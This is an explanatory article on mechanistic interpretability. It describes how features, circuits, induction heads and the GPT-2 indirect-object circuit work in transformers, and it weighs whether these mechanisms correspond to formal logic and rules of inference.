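# Features and circuits in transformers, and whether they map onto formal logic

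## What transformers, features and circuits are, and what a mapping onto logic would require

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text and scores every candidate for what comes next. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Their behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts gradually until the predictions are good. No programmer writes the resulting procedure. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover it from the trained network by working out what the parts compute and how they combine.

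Formal logic is one natural way to write down what such research finds. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as logic gates, which fire or stay silent depending on a true-or-false combination of their inputs. Researchers began tracing mechanisms inside trained networks around 2020, starting with image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used the weights of an image classifier to identify detectors for curves, dog heads and cars.

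### One prompt through a transformer

The prompt "The keys to the cabinet" calls for a plural verb such as "are" because its subject is "keys", even though the singular noun "cabinet" comes between the subject and the verb. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, traced how trained transformers handle sentences of this kind. They looked most closely at Pythia-1b, an open model with about a billion weights.

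The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The five tokens here are "The", "keys", "to", "the" and "cabinet". For each token, the model looks up a vector, which in Pythia-1b is a list of 2,048 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Sixteen layers then read the vectors in turn, and each adds something to them, so the residual stream is a running total of the layers' contributions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which extended circuit analysis to transformers, describes the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

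Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward layer, or MLP. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, and Pythia-1b has eight of them per layer. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, called neurons (8,192 in Pythia-1b), passes each number through a fixed nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The simplest such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Pythia-1b uses a smoother version.

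Only the attention heads move information between positions. Without them, the vector at "cabinet" could not hold anything about "keys", and the model would have to predict the next token from the current token alone. It could still predict "Obama" after "Barack", an example Elhage and colleagues give, but it could not use a distant subject to choose the form of a verb.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To turn logits into probabilities, it exponentiates them and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them. The difference between the logits of "are" and "is" therefore equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Researchers usually use this logit difference to measure what a component contributes.

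### Where a head looks and what it copies

Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. A head has four matrices of learned weights, Q, K, V and O, and computes:

```
score:   sᵢⱼ = (Q xᵢ) · (K xⱼ)
weight:  aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)     (k runs over positions up to i)
output:  hᵢ  = O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ
```

The vector Q xᵢ is the query at the current position, and K xⱼ is the key at position j. Their product is large when the two match. (Standard models also divide the score by the square root of the key's length; Elhage and colleagues leave this factor out.) Suppose the scores from "cabinet" to the five tokens are 0, 4, 0, 0 and 1. The second line of the formula then gives "keys" about 91 percent of the weight, so almost everything the head adds at "cabinet" is what V and O extract from "keys".

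An attention head's queries and keys determine which positions it reads from, separately from the values and outputs, which determine what it copies. If the attention weights aᵢⱼ are recorded and held fixed, the rest of the head's computation is linear.

Because an attention head's choice of where to look and its choice of what to promote cannot depend on each other, some simple logical rules are beyond a single head. Elhage and colleagues studied models with one layer of attention, in which a head can look from the current word back to "keep" and raise the score of some third word. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers found errors of this type in trained models. The correct rule consists of two conditionals, one predicting "mind" after "keep … in" and the other predicting "bay" after "keep … at",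 but one head cannot represent them separately.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Activations are the numbers that a model's components produce on a given input. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations, such as "the subject is plural". Olah and colleagues took features to be directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Projecting the activations onto a direction gives the strength of the feature. Number agreement fits this description well. One head in the fourteenth layer of Pythia-1b carries most of the information about number, and Yao and colleagues found a single direction within its 256 dimensions that has about the same effect on the verb as the whole head. However, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points to recent findings of other interpretable features whose geometry is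 more complicated than one line.

Individual neurons often match no single property. Olah and colleagues describe one in their image model that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. There is evidence for and against this hypothesis. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) adopt a definition that requires that the directions overlap and that some single decoding procedure can still recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

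Three features can be stored in two dimensions as arrows at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first feature is active, with strength t, a readout along its own arrow gives t, and a readout along each of the other two gives −t/2. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the recovery is exact. If all three features are active with equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when none is active, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart. The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) learned triangles of this kind in training. Predicates stored this way are reliable only when few of them hold at once, a restriction that formal logic does not place on predicates.

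To separate overlapping features, researchers train a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). In the form given in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), it takes an activation vector x and computes f = g(W(x − b) + c), where g is typically ReLU and f has many more entries than x. It then reconstructs x as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by the entries of f. The SAE is trained to reconstruct x accurately with few nonzero entries in f. Researchers hope that each entry will correspond to one intelligible feature, but this needs checking case by case. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting point scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. For subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from plain neurons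 were as small as those built from SAE features.

### Circuits, and how to test one

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together account for one behaviour. The components can be whole heads, single neurons or SAE features, usually at specific token positions. Yao and colleagues found a circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b that consists of 18 neurons and one head. Ten neurons at the subject amplify the information about number, the head carries it to the last position, and eight neurons there influence the choice of verb.

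Finding a feature in the activations does not show that the model uses it, so the evidence for a circuit comes from intervention. In ablation, researchers set a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and see what the model can no longer do. This is a blunt method because it removes everything the component was carrying, including information irrelevant to the behavior being studied.

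Activation patching is more selective. It uses two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a clean prompt, "The keys to the cabinet", and a corrupted one, "The key to the cabinet". The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt while overwriting one activation with its saved value. If the output moves from "is" towards "are", that activation carries information about number. Because the prompts share their language, length and structure, the procedure finds only components that deal with the difference between them, and misses any that register that a verb is due. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress this limit and warn that the direction of patching matters. Putting clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour,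 while putting corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

Logic gates explain why restoring a component in a corrupted run and corrupting it in a clean run can give different results. If C is active only when both A and B are, restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't activate C, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in a clean run breaks the output. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough, and corrupting A does no harm because B still activates C. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss half of a circuit.

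Yao and colleagues measured both the necessity and the sufficiency of the circuit. On their test sentences, the full model gives the right verb a log probability 3.48 higher than the wrong one, which makes the right verb about 32 times as likely. When the whole circuit is replaced by its average activations, the gap falls to 0.76, and the right verb is only about twice as likely. The gap has shrunk by 78 percent, so the circuit is 78 percent necessary. To measure sufficiency, they gave the circuit the activations from the partner sentence, whose subject has the other grammatical number. A complete swap of the subject would take the gap from 3.48 to −3.48. The patched circuit took it to −2.29, 83 percent of the way.

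"Sufficient" has a second, stricter use. In *Query Circuits* (2025), a circuit passes the sufficiency test if it can reproduce the behaviour alone, with the remainder of the model out of action. Faithfulness is the better word for this. Arora and colleagues calculate it as

```
faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))
```

where m is the logit difference and "alone" means that every component outside the circuit sits at its average. A score of 1 is perfect. The 83 percent for the agreement circuit is not a faithfulness score, since the rest of Pythia-1b was running normally throughout, and Yao and colleagues do not present the circuit as the complete mechanism. A second head and some neurons at the preposition carry number too, and the selection of the 18 neurons involved judgement by hand.

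### The logic needed

A proposition is a statement that is true or false. Connectives build larger propositions, such as "not P", "P and Q", "P or Q" and "if P then Q", from smaller ones. Standardly, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false.

Predicates express properties and relations of things, and variables stand in for the things. If x ranges over positions in a string, A(x) can mean "the symbol at x is an a" and y < x that y comes earlier. Quantifiers then state how many positions satisfy a condition: ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is at least one". The sentence

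```
∀x ( B(x) → ∃y ( y < x ∧ A(y) ) )
```

means that every b has an a somewhere before it. It is true of the string "aab" and false of "baa". Sentences of this type suit transformers, whose input is a string and whose heads look back over earlier positions.

A rule of inference allows us to draw a conclusion from premises based only on their form. The best known is modus ponens, which allows us to conclude "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". For example, if the subject is plural, the verb is "are"; the subject is plural; so the verb is "are". An argument form is valid when no way of filling it in makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Modus ponens is valid because "if P then Q" is false whenever P is true and Q is false. The form "if P then Q; Q; so P" is invalid because Q can be true when P is false. For example, if it rains, the street gets wet, but the street can also be wet without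 rain.

A conditional, such as "If the subject is plural, the verb is 'are'", is a sentence that can serve as a premise. The rule modus ponens is a procedure that takes any conditional, together with its first half, and produces the second half. Much of the disagreement over whether networks reason logically is about whether a mechanism is more like a conditional or a rule.

### Three claims behind "maps onto logic"

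The weakest kind of mapping onto logic concerns behaviour and requires the model's outputs to equal those of some formula for every input in a stated range. For subject-verb agreement, the formula would make the verb plural exactly when the subject is plural. Pythia-1b nearly matches this formula, getting both sentences right in 94.8 percent of test pairs. Its errors occur when the noun between the subject and the verb differs from the subject in grammatical number.

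With enough freedom in choosing the formula, the behavioural claim holds almost automatically. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves this for transformers that calculate with fixed precision. For each coordinate of the residual stream and each value it can take, there is a formula about string positions that is true exactly where the coordinate has that value. At the bottom layer, the formula lists the tokens whose starting vectors have that value in that coordinate. Later operations on single positions are lookup tables with finitely many rows, which connectives can express; attention takes a longer argument. The theorem covers random weights as well as trained ones, so the existence of a formula is not a discovery about a particular model. Finding a short formula, or one that predicts where the model fails, would be a discovery about that model.

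The component claim is that individual parts of the model correspond to predicates, connectives or quantifiers. It is stronger because it concerns how the model arrives at its outputs. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, a neuron computing ReLU(a + b − 1) is active only when both are 1, so it acts as an AND gate. An attention head that spreads its weight evenly over all earlier positions computes an average, and the average of a 0-or-1 property is above zero exactly when at least one earlier position has the property, as "∃" requires. A proof in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) builds entire transformers this way, using feed-forward layers for the connectives and attention for operators that count positions, but trained transformers need not have the same design. Early evidence from trained networks came from vision, where Olah and colleagues reported circuits that implement AND,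 OR or XOR (one or the other, but not both) over visual features.

The strongest claim is that the model applies rules of inference, which requires more than a logic gate. *Exploring Structures of Inferential Mechanisms through Simplistic Digital Circuits* (2025) considers a single AND gate with inputs a and b and output p. One can read the gate as the rule "if a and b, then p", although the hardware handles only voltages and currents. In standard logic, that conditional implies its contrapositive, "if p is false, then a and b are not both true". The gate cannot draw that conclusion because it computes only from inputs to output. Similarly, a network with "plural subject, plural verb" built into its weights acts in accordance with a conditional without having it as a premise. It is fair to call this a hard-wired rule for that one conditional, but modus ponens must also work for a conditional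 that the model first encounters in the prompt.

### Four tests

Four tests make it possible to check these claims by experiment. The agreement circuit is a useful first case because its mechanism is well understood and is clearly not a deduction.

The test of discrete states is whether internal states stand for definite propositions or predicates. The ten neurons at the subject are strongly active on plural nouns, but on singular nouns they are about as active as on words that aren't nouns. This resembles a predicate, Plural(x), with singular as the default. But activations can vary by degree, so to count as a predicate, their values should fall into separate groups, or the later components should respond as if there were only two values.

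The next test is whether a component acts as a logical operation, such as a connective, a quantifier or a rule. The head in the agreement circuit copies, which is none of these. Of the eight neurons after it, some push towards the correct verb and others push against it. Their sum behaves roughly like a conditional, but no single component does.

To be independent of content, the mechanism must work whatever the sentence is about. Yao and colleagues found the circuit on one template, then tested it on relative clauses, sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and natural sentences from Wikipedia. Necessity ranged from 67 to 86 percent. The circuit also held up on new nouns and verbs, but failed when they appended an adverb. So it works regardless of which noun is plural, but it handles only grammatical number, whereas a rule of inference would have to work for any property put in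 place of "plural".

Steps compose when the output of one serves as a premise of the next. The agreement circuit has several stages, but all those before the verb pass along the same fact. A two-step deduction goes from P and "if P then Q" to Q, and then from Q and "if Q then R" to R. To show composition, a model must have an internal state for Q that appears on the way to R, and patching a different intermediate conclusion into that state must change the final answer to match.

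## Induction heads and the rules attention heads follow

An induction head works with any token, unlike the agreement circuit in Pythia-1b, which carries only grammatical number from a subject to its verb. The head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next again. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the score of "sat". Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs.

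### How two heads complete a pattern

Take the string A B … A, where A and B can be any tokens and the model has to predict what follows the second A. A single first-layer head cannot solve this by matching. It would have to attend to B because B came after A, but its key at that position depends on B alone. An earlier head has to add the missing information, so the mechanism needs two layers:

```
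position:             1        2              …     n
token:                A        B              …     A
after first head:     A        B, prev(A)     …     A
induction head:                key: prev(A)   ←     query: A
                               copies B       →     say(B)
```

The first head, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it. At position 2, it adds a vector to the residual stream that means "the previous token was A". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes, calls this feature prev(A). The second head, the induction head, is in a later layer. Its query at position n comes from the current token, A, and its keys come from the prev features, so the best match is position 2. Its value and output matrices then read the token at position 2, B, and raise its logit, an effect the notes call say(B).

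If A has not occurred before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and copies almost nothing from it. To check that the heads were not relying on familiar phrases, Elhage and colleagues ran their model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right positions.

The same behaviour can come from a different mechanism. There is evidence that in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, an earlier head finds the previous A and copies its position number to the current token. The induction head then adds one to that number and attends to that position. A formula that describes only the behaviour would be the same for both mechanisms.

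### Evidence from training and ablation

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, which they defined as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. They followed 34 models through training. They counted a head as an induction head if, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attended to the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence and raised that token's logit.

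In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the difference between the loss on the 50th token and the loss on the 500th rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed. At 0.4, the model gives the correct 500th token roughly 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Overall loss also dropped unusually fast, which left a visible bump in the training curve. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

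Individual predictions changed as one would expect from copying. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" where the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

All this shows that induction heads and in-context learning arrive together, but something else could cause both. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models may first learn to combine heads across layers at this point, which would make other mechanisms possible too. They therefore changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it, which does the previous-token head's job within a single layer. With this change, one-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier.

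The strongest evidence comes from ablation. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning disappeared. Removing them from small models with MLPs also clearly reduced in-context learning, but the researchers say this only suggests that induction heads account for most of it, since MLPs and attention may produce some of the effect jointly. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, the largest of which had 13 billion weights. For those models, they rely on correlations, sometimes across only 15 snapshots of training, and on the resemblance to small models.

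Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues explain some of the timing in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). They studied a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task. They proved that training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights, and found that only three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. The time the head takes to appear grows with the square of the context length.

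### The rule as a sentence, and what softmax does to it

The induction rule is easy to write as a quantified sentence:

```
predict b at position i  if  ∃j ( j < i ∧ token(j) = b ∧ token(j−1) = token(i) )
```

An induction head predicts token b when b appeared earlier in the text, immediately after a token that matches the current one. This rule is short enough that an automatic method has recovered it from a trained transformer as a readable program.

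The second equals sign lets the formula compare two tokens directly. If the only predicates were of the form "the symbol at x is an a", the formula would have to list every way for two tokens to be the same: both are "cat", or both are "Mrs", and so on through a vocabulary of about 50,000. The head doesn't need such a list because a single matrix can give a high score to any token paired with itself. When Elhage and colleagues multiplied out the relevant weights, the eigenvalues of the result were overwhelmingly positive, as one would expect of a matrix that matches tokens with themselves.

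The head is less faithful to "∃". An existential sentence is true if there is one suitable position, however long the string is. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so a match competes with everything else in the text. Suppose the matching position scores 5 and all the others score 0:

```
100 positions:      e⁵ / (e⁵ + 99)   =  148.4 / 247.4    ≈  60%
1,000 positions:    e⁵ / (e⁵ + 999)  =  148.4 / 1,147.4  ≈  13%
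```

In the longer text, 87 percent of what the head copies comes from irrelevant tokens. To keep 60 percent of the attention among 1,000 positions, the matching token would need a score of about 7.3, and the required score rises with the logarithm of the length of the text.

The head comes much closer to the formula when scores are larger and when attention can go to the start token if nothing matches. Suppose the start token scores 10, a match scores 15 and everything else scores 0. Among 1,000 positions, a match then gets over 99 percent of the attention. Without a match, the start token gets about 96 percent and the head adds very little. This is close to a yes-or-no test for texts of ordinary length, but no fixed set of scores makes it one at every length.

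Repeated matches cause a different problem. If "Mrs Dursley" has occurred twice and "Mrs Potter" once, the sentence above allows both "Dursley" and "Potter" as the next word after "Mrs", though only one can come next. A head that scores the three matches equally gives two thirds of its attention to "Dursley" and one third to "Potter". These proportions estimate how often each name follows "Mrs", whereas "there exists" only states that a match occurs at least once.

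### Skip-grams, absences and counts

Most attention heads are not induction heads, and rules for the others would also be useful. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted such rules automatically from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of each head. The rules explain the features it found in terms of 24,576 input features, which came from an existing autoencoder for the residual stream.

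For each output feature, the weights give two kinds of score. The value score of an input feature k measures how much copying k would activate the output feature. The attention score of a pair (q, k) measures how strongly a position with feature q attends to a position with feature k. When both scores are high, they give a skip-gram rule: if k occurs anywhere earlier and q occurs now, the output feature is active. There are about 600 million pairs, so the researchers kept the 100 keys with the highest value scores and the 100 best queries for each. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by a gradient that estimates each pair's effect on the output feature in sample texts. The final description joins the top-ranked rules with "or".

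One feature in the first layer needs little more than a single rule, "If … then". About 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well, and adding rules improves the approximation. Choosing the rules by gradient gives higher recall (the share of real activations that the rules predict) with fewer rules, but somewhat lower precision (the share of predicted activations that occur). Features in later layers need more rules and are still described less well.

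These results probably overstate the rules' precision. The positive examples were the texts that activated each feature most strongly, and the negative ones were random texts that did not activate it. Few of the random texts would have been cases where a rule applies but the feature stays inactive.

Some near misses fail to activate a feature because another word is present. One first-layer feature is active on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, but not if "twitter" has appeared. The position with "twitter" attracts more attention from "com" than "://" does (a score of 0.097 against 0.079), and copying from it does not help activate the feature. Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, but an absence rule is very hard to detect this way. The top examples would all be web addresses without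 "twitter", and nothing in them would show that the word's absence matters.

To confirm the effect, the researchers added one to four copies of the distracting word to the start of texts that activated a feature. Activation fell further with each copy. In ordinary text, between 5 and 25 percent of the examples that fit a skip-gram rule also contain its distractor.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for how common absence rules are: over a fourth of features as early as the first layer in the abstract, over a third in the introduction, and a majority of skip-gram features in the results section. A chart in the appendix shows the share rising in higher layers, so the largest figure may cover the whole model. All three figures depend on a rough criterion based only on the highest-scoring pair for each feature.

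The third type is the counting rule. One feature in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" has appeared several times. Friedman and colleagues isolated only a few examples.

| Rule | Example | Nearest formula |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | "If … then" | then(i) ∧ ∃j ( j < i ∧ If(j) ) |
| Absence | a web address, unless "twitter" came earlier | com(i) ∧ ∃j ( j < i ∧ ://(j) ) ∧ ¬∃j ( j < i ∧ twitter(j) ) |
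| Counting | "games", several times | at least c positions j ≤ i satisfy games(j) |

The formulas simplify what the heads do. "Twitter" has a value score of −0.007, so it hardly lowers the feature directly. Instead, it draws attention away from "://", and one mention may only weaken the feature where the formula would switch it off. The difference between checking that a word is absent and counting words is therefore one of degree. If promoting and suppressing words are equally strong, the head compares how many there are of each, and no formula built from ∀, ∃ and connectives can express "more of these than of those" for strings of every length.

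Several heads may also implement one rule together. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report significant evidence of attention superposition, in which a feature is spread across heads. Friedman and colleagues describe each head separately, so they would capture such a feature only in pieces.

### Matching by meaning in larger models

Olsson and colleagues had already noticed that some induction heads in their 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. They gave the model lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the digit depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. One head directed about 65 percent of its attention to earlier lines of the same category, even though the words differed. On random tokens, it behaved as an ordinary induction head. To describe this head, the quantified sentence would need "is similar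 to" in place of "is the same token as".

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined what attention heads match in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model answers "Sally". Expanding the attention scores into pairs of features showed that the heads that copy the name attend more both to names in general and to tokens with the feature "name of an aunt or uncle". When the researchers suppressed that feature in the keys of those heads, the model stopped copying and suggested common names for aunts instead.

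Even the previous-token step depends on content here. The heads that link "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it respond mainly to a first name that follows a title. For "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", the scores from two matches add together, one on the token "Mary" and one on the aunt-or-uncle feature. Kamath and colleagues can identify which features raise a position's score, but they have no automatic way to explain why that position scores higher than the others.

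*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) separates copying by token from copying by meaning in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For example, a model may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". A token-level induction head attends to the next fragment, while a concept-level induction head attends to the end of the word, where the model tends to store the whole word's meaning. To find concept-level heads, the researchers used a prompt with no repetition that ended in the word's first fragment. At the position just before that fragment, they patched in one head's output from a prompt where the word had occurred earlier, then checked whether the second fragment became more likely to follow the first. A head with this effect probably carries the whole word, because the next token at the patched position is the first fragment, not the second.

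In Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, ablating the concept-level heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying word for word. Ablating the token-level heads left it unable to copy nonsense but did not harm its performance on the semantic tasks. With 32 token-level heads removed, the model paraphrased text it should have repeated, changing "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" to "I have reread my comments on his lines". The two kinds of head were less clearly separated in Pythia-6.9b.

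The concept-level heads carry information that is largely independent of language. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' outputs while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese word for "child".

### Function-vector heads

In-context learning has a second, now more common meaning, which is learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Suppose a prompt gives pairs of opposites, such as "hot, cold" and "big, small", and ends with "fast". Literal induction can't complete the last pair, because "fast" has not appeared earlier in the prompt and so there is no following word to copy. The model has to work out the task and apply it to a new word.

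Function-vector heads produce a compact representation of the task. To find them, researchers shuffle the answers in the example pairs so that the prompt no longer shows a consistent task. They then replace one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measure how much this restores the correct answer. Feucht and colleagues found that function-vector heads and concept-level heads play different roles in translation. Patching function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one changed the output language to English but kept the word's meaning. The two kinds of head resemble a function and its argument. Some researchers describe function-vector heads as performing induction over abstract variables.

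In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. Heads that score highly as one type tend to score fairly highly as the other, so ablating induction heads can also remove some function-vector heads. When ablating one type, the researchers therefore left intact the top 2 percent of heads of the other type. In models above a billion weights, ablating induction heads then reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads reduced it severely, and the gap between the two types grew with model size.

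Yin and Steinhardt also measured the effect of the ablations as Olsson and colleagues had, by the difference in loss between early and late tokens. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million weights, though the difference shrank with scale. So the two papers disagree less than they seem to. Induction heads help a model use repetition in a long text, but the evidence no longer supports them as the main mechanism for learning a task from examples.

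Induction heads may be a step towards function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and none changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism makes the function-vector mechanism easier to learn, but they did not test this by suppressing induction heads during training.

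### How close induction comes to inference

An induction head closely resembles modus ponens. If "A B" earlier in the prompt is read as "if A, then B", a later A matches the "if" part and the head predicts B. It can do this with a pair it never saw in training, unlike a network with a rule such as "plural subject, plural verb" built into its weights.

The pair "A B", however, shows only that B followed A once, which doesn't guarantee that B will follow A again. After "Mrs Dursley" appears in a text, "Potter" can still follow the next "Mrs". The inference is therefore not logically valid, and an induction head predicts the wrong token whenever the text breaks the earlier pattern. Olsson and colleagues chose the name by analogy with inductive reasoning, and the head's output is best understood as a guess that is right often enough to lower the loss.

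The small models do very well on the test of independence from content, since their heads work on random tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a less clear case, because its copying on the "Aunt Sally" prompt depends on a feature specific to the names of aunts and uncles. Results are also mixed on the test of logical operations. Matching tokens approximates equality well, but attention only approximates "∃", and its accuracy depends on the scores and the length of the text. On the test of discrete states, prev(A) represents a definite fact about a position, and the small models have a different such state for each token, but the attention weights that use it vary continuously.

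Composition happens both within a single pass through the model and across the text it generates. Within a pass, the previous-token head records which token came before, and the induction head uses that record. The record is a real intermediate state, but it is not itself a conclusion reached by induction. Longer chains run through the text. Once the model has produced B, B becomes the current token, and the head can look up what followed B last time, which is how it repeats a whole sentence. Because each step starts from a token already in the text, the next prediction builds on a wrong token just as it would on a correct one.

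## The circuit that completes a name in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small also has induction heads, and in at least one task it uses them for something other than continuing a repeated pattern. The task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It is called indirect object identification because "Mary" is the indirect object of the second clause. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traces how the model does this through 26 of its 144 attention heads. The abstract of the conference version, which counts 28 heads, describes the task as one "that requires logical reasoning".

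Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3 percent of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as likely as "John". Researchers still use the task as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy is about 80 percent, presumably because the right name must have a higher logit than every other token, not just the other name.

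### Three steps and seven kinds of head

A simple procedure solves the task: find all the names in the prompt, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. As a condition on the answer b, this is

```
answer b  if  ∃j ( Name(j) ∧ token(j) = b ∧ ¬∃k ( k ≠ j ∧ token(k) = b ) )
```

That is, b is a name that appears exactly once in the prompt. The formula needs equality, as the induction rule did, and also negation.

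Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with layers and heads both numbered from zero.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | where the first "John" is |
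| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | a signal that steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | the names | a lower logit for whichever name it attends to |
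| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies by head | little, until the name movers are gone |

The model detects the repetition at the second "John" in two ways. Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after it, as they would to predict "went" again, but here later heads use the output as a pointer to the first "John". How an induction head produces this pointer remains unknown. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry the information to the end of the prompt and add it to the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it.

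Name movers copy names in general. When Wang and colleagues passed names directly through the value and output matrices of these heads, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with under 20 percent for an average head. Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 have less clear roles. They spread their attention over several tokens, and the researchers call them "fuzzy" members of their classes.

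### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching can't show which head acts on which. If an experimenter changes the output of one head, every later component that reads the residual stream may change too, so the effect on the answer could be direct or could pass through several other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to isolate the effect of one component, the sender, on another, the receiver. It takes four runs of the model:

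1. Run the original prompt and save all activations.
2. Do the same for a prompt with three unrelated names, in which no name is repeated.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the second prompt. Hold all other heads at their original values, and record what the receiver computes.
4. Run the original prompt a last time, with the receiver set to the recorded value and everything after it free to respond. Measure the logit difference.

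Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks every route through them. The MLPs can still change, so an effect that passes through an MLP counts as direct.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. Patching the paths from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 to the logits lowered the logit difference most. These heads are the name movers. Patching paths into the name movers' queries then identified four S-inhibition heads. Patching paths into the values of those four heads identified the duplicate-token and induction heads, and patching paths into the induction heads' keys identified the previous-token heads.

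### Backup heads and negative heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, so the model can output the remaining name without them. Heads that had contributed little before the ablation now did the copying. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest effect "backup name movers". Four of them had already behaved like weak name movers, and the other four behaved in various ways, such as attending equally to both names.

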